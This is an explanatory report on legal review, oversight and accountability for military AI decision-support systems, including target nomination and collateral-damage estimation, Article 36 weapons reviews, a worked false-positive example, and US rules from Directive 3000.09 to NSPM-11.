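# Oversight and accountability for military decision-support algorithms

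## What is a military decision-support algorithm, and what does overseeing one involve?

A military decision-support system is software that gives military personnel predictions, rankings or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Its algorithm is the procedure that turns data into those outputs. Such a system might flag a vehicle in a satellite image or estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill. In either case, a person formally decides what to do. Armed forces also use such software for supplies, maintenance and personnel, but the hard questions about oversight concern decisions to kill or detain people.

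Militaries had decision-support tools decades before the current wave of AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and anyone who knows the formula can check it. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which the software derives its own rules from examples. Such a program labels an object a missile because it resembles objects that people labelled as missiles in the training data. It may handle problems too messy for hand-written rules, but its users often cannot tell why it produced a particular output.

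Military decision-support algorithms have several quite different uses. Target nomination means proposing a person or object for attack. A program might add a man to a list because his movements and phone calls resemble those of suspected fighters. Threat ranking puts dangers in order, so that an air-defence crew looking at a dozen radar tracks sees the one most likely to be an incoming missile at the top. Civilian-harm estimation, which militaries call collateral damage estimation, produces a score based on the weapon, the type of target, and the civilians and buildings nearby. In many modern militaries, an officer must seek approval from someone more senior if the score is above a set threshold, according to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross. In detention, a program might score how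 likely a prisoner is to return to the fighting, and an officer might rely on that score when deciding whether to hold him for another six months.

### Advice and weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares these weapons with decision-support systems by dividing targeting into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means of attacking them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can be used in all four, although their use in setting objectives was still more hoped for than practised when the paper was written.

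An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter also attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision support must concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. The difference between the systems also makes it less clear that a state must put decision-support software through a weapons review, the legal examination of a new weapon before use.

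Whether a system supports decisions or automates them depends heavily on how people use it. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without the operator. Software that cannot fire a weapon can also move towards automation if the person in charge approves whatever it recommends. Blanchard and Bruun say this could happen with the Israeli system Habsora without well-designed controls, even though humans formally authorise the strikes. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when it sometimes appears to weaken it.

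### The rules a strike must satisfy

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to an attack whether or not software helped plan it. They appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and the ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are.

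Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The comparison depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so a flawed estimate matters even if, by luck, nobody dies. A collateral damage score estimates only the civilian harm. It does not measure military advantage or determine what counts as excessive.

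The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

The ICRC holds that humans must make these determinations and cannot transfer them to a program. Holland Michel describes a hypothetical series of strikes that follow a system's recommendations and harm no civilians. If nobody in the chain of command understood how the system worked, and everyone trusted it on its record alone, Holland Michel argues, that record would not prove that the attackers had met their legal duties. An instrument's past accuracy is a good guide only while conditions stay the same, and an enemy has every reason to change them. Some commanders will still find this standard too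 strict, since people rely on many instruments they cannot explain.

### From sensor to strike

*AI Decision Support Systems* (2026), a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, outlines a case that shows the steps from data to attack. With a little elaboration, the case also shows where checks are possible.

Analysts use the software to find and rank targets in their area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social-media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movement. Checking the *data* means finding out how old each item is, where it came from and whether the enemy could have planted it. It also means checking the background maps, because if a map puts a clinic in the wrong place, the error carries into every later calculation about that area.

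The software classifies the vehicles as enemy armour and places them near the top of its list. Testers mostly check the model earlier, by running it on cases where they already know the right answer, preferably from similar terrain, and they run it again after each update. But machine-learning systems can fail in ways that nobody can anticipate in testing, which is a good reason to have other checks later.

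The analyst sees a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and a collateral damage estimate beside each entry. Oversight should include a separate check of this *interface*, including whether the analyst can open the original image and whether rejecting a target takes more clicks than accepting it. A label reading "85 per cent" does not show what the vehicle might be if the identification is wrong.

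The *analyst* then has to check the recommendation against other information. The ICRC considers it unlikely that an attacker who judges a target lawful solely from one system's output has met the duty to assess the available information. The obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. This bias grows when the output matches what the analyst already expected.

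Suppose the analyst is satisfied and asks for strike options. The software pairs aircraft with munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the vehicles are about to leave, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The only bomb available has a larger blast radius, and the estimate of civilian harm goes up. A military lawyer now advises on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and needs more than the score to do so. For instance, older estimation tools may leave out civilians who are walking or driving past the target at the time of the strike, and a lawyer who doesn't know this can't correct for it.

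The *commander* weighs the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians, and can approve, refuse, wait or pass the decision upwards. After the strike, analysts carry out an *assessment* of whether the attack destroyed the vehicles and whether it harmed civilians. They can use the findings to correct the earlier checks only if someone has recorded what the software recommended, which version produced the recommendation and what harm it predicted. Without that record, investigators may discover that a strike went wrong but not that the software contributed.

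All of this takes time, and saving time is a main reason for buying the software. Holland Michel cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut the work of developing a course of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Some of the time saved comes from linking programs so that each one's output feeds the next with no person in between. If three linked programs identify a threat, plan an attack and choose a weapon, and each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three will be right only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857), while the user sees a single recommendation. Real errors are seldom independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a user who trusts each part may still have too much confidence in the whole. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* therefore argues for layers of safeguards across the system's life and the targeting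 cycle, beyond a legal review alone.

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users, is the largest well-documented attempt to join these steps. Its main product is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and that the data company Palantir became the main industrial partner. The system gives commanders a digital map, and every US regional combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It has also taken over the work of "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). By September 2026 it had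 more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

That AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described the process, which he called revolutionary, in remarks that DefenseScoop (2026) reported. A few mouse clicks turn something on the screen into a detection. The detection moves into a workflow, the system proposes courses of action and suitable weapons platforms, and the user can then act on the target, "all from one system". This creates a practical problem for overseers, because when analysts passed work between separate systems, each handover gave someone a chance to object. A military that removes the handovers has to build those chances back in deliberately. Bloomberg (2026) reported that in a March 2026 memo making Maven a permanent programme, the Pentagon promised rigorous testing standards and "clear lines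 of accountability for performance".

### Oversight, accountability and independence

Monitoring, audit, oversight and accountability are different activities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a tool for estimating collateral damage regularly underestimates deaths in apartment blocks. Monitoring means continually collecting and examining evidence about how the tool performs and what harm follows, which is how someone would notice the pattern. An audit is an examination with a defined scope and a stated standard. An auditor might compare predicted with actual deaths in the records of 200 strikes. Oversight is the wider authority to demand such work, question the people responsible and require a change, perhaps by barring the tool from cities. Accountability begins when an officer who kept using the tool after a warning has to answer for doing so. *Accountability for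 the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* defines accountability as an obligation to explain one's action to a forum. The forum might be a court, a parliamentary committee or a superior officer.

In *War-Algorithm Accountability* (2016), a report for the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), Dustin Lewis, Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh mapped routes to accountability for "war algorithms". They define a war algorithm as any algorithm that is written in computer code, works through a constructed system and can operate in relation to armed conflict. The definition is deliberately broad and includes decision support. In a companion essay, *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War* (2016), they object that debate about autonomous weapons leaves out every other wartime function that algorithms perform, however widespread.

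Their first route is state responsibility. A claimant must identify a rule of international law, show a breach, attribute the breach to a state and address any excuse before reaching a remedy such as reparations. The second route is individual responsibility for international crimes, above all war crimes. A court must establish that a person committed the crime, consider any justification or excuse, and sentence the person if it convicts. In its work on autonomous weapons, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) treats these two bodies of rules as complementary. A state can owe a remedy even when no single person is guilty of a crime.

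Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that both routes rarely produce results in practice. States largely control their own compliance, and in 2015 they failed to agree on a new forum to examine it. Criminal law is also hard to apply to systems that many people build and run, because it assigns guilt to individuals. The operator may then take the blame for a failure that began with a programmer, a data supplier or a procurement office. The formal routes still have some use, but a military could cause a good deal of harm through faulty software without the matter ever reaching a court.

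Lewis and colleagues call the third route "scrutiny governance". It covers internal or external scrutiny, monitoring and regulation of the people who design, develop or use a war algorithm. It does not depend on anyone having broken the law, so an overseer can act on a near miss, or on a bad design before its first use. The category is very wide, though, and includes independent monitoring, codes of conduct, software built so that others can audit it, and self-regulation by technologists. Lewis and colleagues offer no test for telling strong scrutiny from weak.

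Such a test would have to measure independence, among other things. Internal oversight is done by people who answer to the military chain of command or the defence minister. External oversight is done by people whom the military cannot appoint, direct, dismiss or silence. Many bodies fall between the two, and four questions help to place them: who appoints the overseer, who funds it, who controls access to information, and who can suppress the findings.

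An overseer may be independent of a defence ministry in some respects and dependent on it in others. A university team looks external, but if it works under a ministry contract, sees only the data that the ministry selects and needs clearance to publish, the ministry controls most of its work. An inspector inside the ministry may read every system log and still need the minister's permission to release a report. A human rights organisation hires its own staff, raises its own money and publishes what it likes, but it may never obtain the log that would show whether software nominated a target.

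## What does international law require before adoption?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the main international rule on adopting new military technology. It requires a state that is party to the treaty to determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The government conducts this weapons review itself, and no outside body has to approve the result.

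Additional Protocol I does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". This hardly matters for a missile, which is clearly a weapon, but a program that ranks buildings for attack is harder to classify. If it is not a weapon, means or method, a state can adopt it without a review under Article 36.

### Who has to carry out a review

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct legal reviews. Others may conduct them without disclosing it, but many parties are probably in breach.

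The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, but both conduct legal reviews of new weapons. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), which the ICRC published to help states run reviews, dates the formal US procedure to 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted. The US treats the reviews as Defense Department policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls them the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a legal duty. A government can narrow a policy more easily than a treaty obligation, and the US policy is already narrower than Article 36 because it covers only "weapons or weapons systems" and leaves out other means and methods of warfare.

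Some lawyers argue that every state has to conduct reviews, whatever treaties it has joined. Lawand reasons that since no state may use illegal weapons, any state that takes its obligations seriously has to check what it buys. The ICRC also relies on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan accepts that this duty requires a legal check before a military fields something new, but considers it weaker than Article 36 because it does not apply while a system is still under study and requires a check only against humanitarian law. These limits matter for software because developers have usually settled a program's design and training data by the time it is ready to field, and a check confined to humanitarian law would not cover privacy questions about how they got that data.

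Lawyers also differ over how formal the process must be. The ICRC (2016) holds that each party needs at least a standing procedure, which other parties may ask about. Buchan thinks a temporary committee or a single official would satisfy the treaty, and that in principle a battlefield commander with a legal adviser would too. But Buchan doubts that a commander could carry out the process for complex AI, having neither engineers to explain the system nor specialists in every relevant branch of law.

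### How a review proceeds

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy a program that uses phone and movement data to identify suspected fighters. The reviewers first decide whether Article 36 applies. If it does, they should start with a light review while the ministry is still studying the idea, then examine the program more closely during development or purchase. The ministry has to do its own review even if the vendor or an allied government has already declared the program lawful. Britain, for example, does its own reviews of equipment that another country's forces already use.

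Next the reviewers collect the facts. They are mainly lawyers, so they need engineers, and perhaps the company's staff, to explain the training process and the test results. Buchan says the technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. Good test scores that nobody can explain are not enough, because Buchan warns that the system's compliance "may be more luck than judgement".

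The reviewers next look for a legal rule that bans or restricts this particular technology, as treaties do for blinding lasers and biological weapons. They find none for targeting software, so they turn to general rules, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. Commanders normally apply those three rules strike by strike, so the reviewers ask whether the program would make the rules harder to follow. They must also consider human rights and environmental law. A program that depends on mass surveillance could raise privacy problems, especially for parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court applies an eight-part test to such surveillance.

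The reviewers judge the normal or expected use of the program and need not anticipate every misuse. They can approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that identifies fighters accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse in rough conditions. The reviewers can give commanders a checklist that reflects those limits. They might restrict an AI system to defensive tasks or predictable surroundings. Such conditions must appear in the rules of engagement or operating procedures, because an analyst is unlikely to read the legal opinion.

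States usually classify their legal reviews, so outsiders seldom read them. Buchan says this secrecy has led to doubts about whether some states conduct reviews rigorously, or at all. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures, and the ICRC wants them to share the process, though not necessarily the outcomes. Even then, outsiders might learn that a ministry has a review committee but not whether it has ever rejected anything.

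### Does the rule cover software that only advises?

The case for including decision support starts from a 2003 definition by Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces. Under this definition, means of warfare include equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan applies it to three Israeli systems. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Where's Daddy? tracks them to their homes, and Gospel (Habsora) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare because they help people find targets, even though humans make the final decisions. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, likewise argue that such systems have become part of the core work of identifying, selecting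 and nominating targets.

Klonowska (2022) offers four criteria for deciding which software needs a review: whether its use could lead the state to break international law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it interprets or filters information into something a soldier can act on, and whether the military intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts would be ruled out early. A plain video feed might matter a great deal to a strike, but it fails the third criterion because it only displays information. Target-recognition software running on that feed meets all four.

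Buchan makes a similar distinction and excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. That exclusion is hard to maintain once a targeting program relies on the same map.

The opposing argument is that decision support only provides information. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) set out this view in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for Danish defence officials, while discussing what the law expects of commanders. One could say that the software supplies the results of data analysis much as human analysts do, and analysts don't undergo weapons reviews. The law on cyber operations gives this argument some support. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to that law, calls for legal reviews of cyber means of warfare, and many states now conduct them. But Klonowska notes that these reviews don't cover cyber espionage because it only collects information passively.

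The dispute is over whether a ranked list of targets is more than collected information, and it seems to be. As Trabucco and Larsen themselves point out, the software frames the military problem and proposes solutions, and its users may be unable to trace how it reached them. A human analyst can at least answer questions about a recommendation.

Trabucco and Larsen object on more practical grounds, arguing that militaries already test new systems heavily when they buy them and that this testing could address many of Klonowska's concerns. They concede that it may involve less scrutiny under humanitarian law, and suggest that procurement could include a legal review designed for software that is not a weapon. This would achieve much of what Article 36 does without requiring agreement on the definition of "means". But it depends on the testing taking place, and Assaad and Dorsey argue in their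 paper for Perry World House that developers and militaries have often sidelined testing to field AI faster.

Some states already review more than weapons in the ordinary sense. McClelland's approach, for example, includes mine-clearance vehicles. In a 2017 paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland agreed that reviewers should consider a targeting sensor when a military buys it as part of a missile system, but they said that what else counts as a "means" is "up for debate". The ICRC would include decision support built into weapon platforms as a means of warfare, and decision support that influences how forces use their weapons as a method. Blanchard and Bruun, who report that position, add that states have yet to address the question systematically. Little public evidence shows any state reviewing stand-alone targeting software. The case for including software that nominates targets is stronger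 than the case for excluding it, but a military that wants to be sure of a review will have to require it in its own rules.

### What evidence should a reviewer demand?

Return to the ministry's program. Suppose it will score 500,000 people in a region where 2% of them are fighters. It catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. Those rates sound respectable, and they produce these numbers:

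| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighters | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 480,200 | 490,000 |
| Total | 18,800 | 481,200 | 500,000 |

The program classifies 489,200 people correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 98%. Yet 9,800 of the 18,800 people it flags (52%) are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so the program's small error rate among civilians produces more names than its high success rate among fighters. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because a program that flagged nobody would be right about all 490,000 civilians and score 98.0%, slightly better than this program's 97.8%.

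The vendor's tests may hide the problem even if the vendor is honest. If testers used equal numbers of fighters and civilians, about 98% of the people flagged in the test would be fighters. The reviewer should therefore ask how many wrong flags to expect in the actual population, and how that number changes if the estimate that 2% are fighters is wrong. For example, if only 1% are fighters, 69% of the people flagged would be civilians.

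The reviewer should also ask how the testers knew who was a fighter. If they took the labels from old intelligence assessments, the test measures how well the program agrees with earlier analysts, who may have been wrong. The reviewer also needs separate error rates for the groups most likely to resemble fighters in the data, because a program that wrongly flags 2% of civilians overall could wrongly flag 20% of police officers. The ICRC warns that these systems may fail to account for certain civilians, including people with disabilities and people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers.

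If a ministry replies that analysts will check every name, it should test the analysts and the software together. If the analysts remove half of the wrong flags and keep all the right ones, 4,900 civilians remain on a list of 13,900, more than a third. A second source with the same error rates as the first program, but unrelated errors, would help much more, leaving 196 civilians among about 8,300 names, or 2.4%. But if both sources rely on the same phone records, both could wrongly flag a civilian who bought a fighter's old phone.

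The program could still be lawful for some purposes. One person in 50 in the general population is a fighter, compared with almost one in two of those flagged, so a flag could be very useful for deciding where to look next. But it is not adequate proof that someone is a lawful target, because the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and the flag is wrong more often than right. A sensible condition would be that a flag may open an inquiry but never count as the identification.

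Volume partly determines whether analysts can keep to that condition. Trabucco and Larsen report that Gospel can generate 200 targets in 10 days, while 25 to 30 human analysts would need about 200 days. If a ministry plans to work at that pace, the pace is part of the expected use, and the reviewer should ask how many people will check the targets and how long they will have for each one. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, because the problem was less their design than how people used them. A review that covered the planned workload would be more likely to catch this problem.

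### When does an update call for a new review?

Article 36 applies to "new" means of warfare, but software can change every week. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, and rejects the idea that reviewers must examine an AI system continuously throughout its life. For example, a military would have to review a program that defends its own networks again if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but would not have to review a drone again if engineers made it lighter to save fuel.

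Others want reviews to continue after deployment. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception to in-service use. Assaad and Dorsey argue that one review before deployment is not enough for models that change afterwards. They also worry that a system's purpose may change. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but its operators later experimented with it and used it for targeting. An approval for the first use would not cover the second. Buchan's test should apply to that case, and Britain's stated policy is to review a system again after any change in its use or capability.

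Retraining is harder to classify, because the purpose can stay the same while the errors change. Suppose the vendor retrains the ministry's program so that it flags 95% of fighters, but also wrongly flags 4% of civilians, up from 2%. It now finds 500 more fighters and flags 9,800 more civilians. Anyone who checked only for a new function would miss this. Moving the old version to a region with fewer fighters would also make its flags less reliable, even if the code stayed the same.

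Reviewers could address both sides' concerns by writing limits into their approval, covering the purpose, the region and the highest acceptable rate of wrong flags. Technicians would run a fixed set of tests after every update, and the lawyers would reopen the review only if the results or the planned use fell outside the limits. A security patch would then usually need only these tests. This scheme doesn't suit a model that keeps learning during operations as well, because the version in use may no longer be the one the technicians tested. Reviewers might reasonably forbid such learning.

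Buchan holds that a state must also review existing systems again when its international obligations change, so the negotiations at the United Nations could eventually affect software already in service.

### What do the non-binding commitments add?

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support, since its definition of AI includes making predictions and generating recommendations. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. The declaration's ten measures include that staff should exercise "appropriate care" with military AI, a phrase that West notes is not a standard in humanitarian or criminal law. Staff should also have enough training to understand a system's limits and reduce automation bias. Under the most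 concrete measure for oversight, states should make the methods, data and documentation behind their systems auditable by "their relevant defense personnel", so the oversight is internal. An endorsing state doesn't have to show anything to an outsider and faces no consequences for ignoring the declaration.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits also deal with military AI in general. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, and the 2024 summit in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) credits the Declaration and the summits with raising awareness, but objects to their abstract language of "responsibility". The organisation fears that states will treat their existing legal obligations as voluntary good conduct.

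The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI in December 2024. Under a later resolution, 80/58, governments and other organisations met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges. Decision support falls within the scope of both resolutions. The exchanges gave states a place to discuss it, an advance on a year earlier, when Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating such systems. But such talks do not create obligations.

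The process most likely to produce actual rules covers only autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on these weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). A system whose every recommendation needs a person's approval would ordinarily fall outside the talks. This could give militaries an incentive to keep someone at the screen to approve whatever the software proposes, which would avoid the new rules without adding much human judgement. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states could add decision support to the work on autonomous weapons or give it a process of its own. Adding it would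 draw on a decade of expertise but might overload the talks, while a separate process would need time and money and could produce contradictory rules.

The ICRC has the most practical recommendations for decision support. It accepts that good software could help commanders meet their duty to assess all the available information, and it does not ask for a ban. But it urges caution, above all with tools that recommend a course of action or make predictions. It says militaries should design and use these systems so that people can understand and challenge the outputs, check them against another source and disregard them where appropriate. People also need time to deliberate, and the ICRC points out that militaries already recognise "tactical patience", or intentionally slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Reviewers could turn most of these recommendations into conditions of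 approval, such as requiring that outputs be checked against a second source.

Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place, including meaningful human control and systems whose outputs people can explain and trace. The organisation argues that militaries are fielding AI faster than anyone can test it, which leaves legal reviewers without adequate information. It adds that a military that chooses to speed up its attacks cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The second argument is persuasive even if one rejects the moratorium. Compliance with the moratorium would be hard to verify, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a military used software to nominate a target. The moratorium could also take away tools that sometimes help to spare civilians.

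Some states argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons, as Dustin Lewis (2019) noted in *Legal Reviews of Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the ICRC's blog. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement before the November decision, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The United States has long declined to adopt "meaningful human control" as a standard and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive on autonomous weapons. West explains the US reasoning that a person can have complete control over a weapon and still use it badly, and that the right amount of human involvement varies by weapon and situation. West also finds existing law adequate if commanders get predictable systems and proper training. The weakness of this position is that flexible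 standards need someone to apply them strictly, and under Article 36 the reviewers work for the government that wants the system.

States may find it easier to agree on reviews than on a treaty. In 2022 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States proposed good practices for autonomous weapons, including how to conduct legal reviews. Human Rights Watch wants a process to develop common practices on testing, legal reviews and auditing for military AI more broadly. States could start by publishing the questions their reviewers ask about targeting software, which would reveal very little about any particular system.

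## What national rules should be in place, and what do existing ones say?

Article 36 may not cover software that only advises, so most checks on it before adoption will have to come from a country's own rules. Some are statutes, while others are presidential orders or a defence ministry's internal directives. A minister can rewrite a directive and a president can cancel a predecessor's order, but only the legislature can repeal a statute.

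### What must the rules settle?

Before a ministry adopts the program from the previous section, which uses phone and movement data to flag suspected fighters, the rules should answer seven questions. The table gives answers that might suit this program, though others could be just as reasonable. If the rules leave a question open, someone will have to settle it under pressure after units have started using the software.

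| Matter | Question | A possible rule for this program |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | What may people use it for, and what may they never use it for? | A flag may open an inquiry. Nobody may treat it as the identification of a target. |
| Approval | Who can say yes, and to what exactly? | A named official outside the buying office approves each use in each region. |
| Tests | What must testers show first? | Error rates for the software and its analysts together, on local data, after every update. |
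| Impact assessment | Who could suffer harm, and is the benefit worth it? | A written estimate of how many civilians it will wrongly flag, with separate figures for groups such as police officers. |
| Records | What must the system store? | The version, the data, the recommendation and what the analyst did with it. |
| Waivers | Who may skip a requirement, and for how long? | The deputy minister, for 90 days, with written reasons to the legislature. |
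| Withdrawal | Which results end its use? | Use stops if wrong flags exceed the approved limit in two monthly samples running. |

Approval should cover what the software will be used for as well as the software itself, because the same product can do both harmless and dangerous work. Project Maven, for example, moved from video analysis to targeting.

Waivers are harder to design. If the rules allow no exceptions, commanders in an emergency will probably ignore the rules, and nobody will record it. If waivers are easy to get and never expire, they become routine.

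The ministry should set the conditions for withdrawing the program before units rely on it, because its judgement will change once they do. By then it will have retrained analysts and perhaps retired the older tools, so it may start to tolerate an error rate that would have ruled out a purchase.

### How far does Directive 3000.09 reach?

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, adding ethical principles, a decision flowchart and a working group. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's announcement, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged.

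The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it does not require manual control of the weapon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate autonomously.

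Senior officials normally review autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development. Before anyone uses it in operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review for an "urgent military need".

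This is quite precise about approval and waivers, but the whole process is internal. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the Pentagon doesn't discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the reviewers refuse approval.

The directive covers only some decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find targets, point them out to an operator or prioritize them, as long as a person selects the target. Software that does this inside a missile battery must therefore meet the directive's general design and testing requirements, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. A stand-alone program that sends recommendations to many different units is not clearly part of a weapon system. NOTUS's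 *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no testing protocols specific to AI.

A drone that can choose one target by itself may need senior officials' approval twice, while a program that proposes hundreds of targets to human analysts may need neither approval. The drone's autonomy justifies special care, but the program could contribute to far more deaths if the analysts trust it too much.

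One remedy is to change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the "AI-enabled kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike, as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the existing definitions. Either approach could cover some targeting software, but a definition based on autonomy still fits poorly when a person approves every strike. It would be simpler to write separate rules for software that influences decisions to use force, whether or not it is classified as a weapon.

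### What did NSM-25 require, and what replaced it?

The United States briefly had national rules that covered decision-support algorithms. In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) with a framework for governing AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The framework applied to uses of AI in general, so it covered these algorithms whether or not they counted as weapons.

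It began with a list of prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties or collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. They also could not remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The second group was "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect matters such as safety or civil liberties. For these uses, agencies had to assess risks and impacts, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it and train its operators. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements, and agencies had to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses.

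This framework came closer to answering all seven questions than any other American rules that have taken effect. It lasted less than two years, and its weaknesses were that agencies largely judged their own compliance and that it rested on the president's authority alone.

The Pentagon changed its AI policy before the White House did. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy stating that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). Hegseth also told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The company Anthropic refused contract changes that removed its own restrictions, and a public dispute followed.

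The "any lawful use" rule governs contracts, so it stops a company from keeping its own list of forbidden uses, but the military can still forbid a use through its own policies. The rule also makes the law more important as a safeguard, and the law requires particularly little of decision support. It could be lawful to use a program that ranks people for attack even if the program never had a legal review, an impact assessment or a realistic test. The Pentagon's own policies have to require those safeguards, and Liang reads Hegseth's order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

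On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's first stated aim is adoption, and it directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first.

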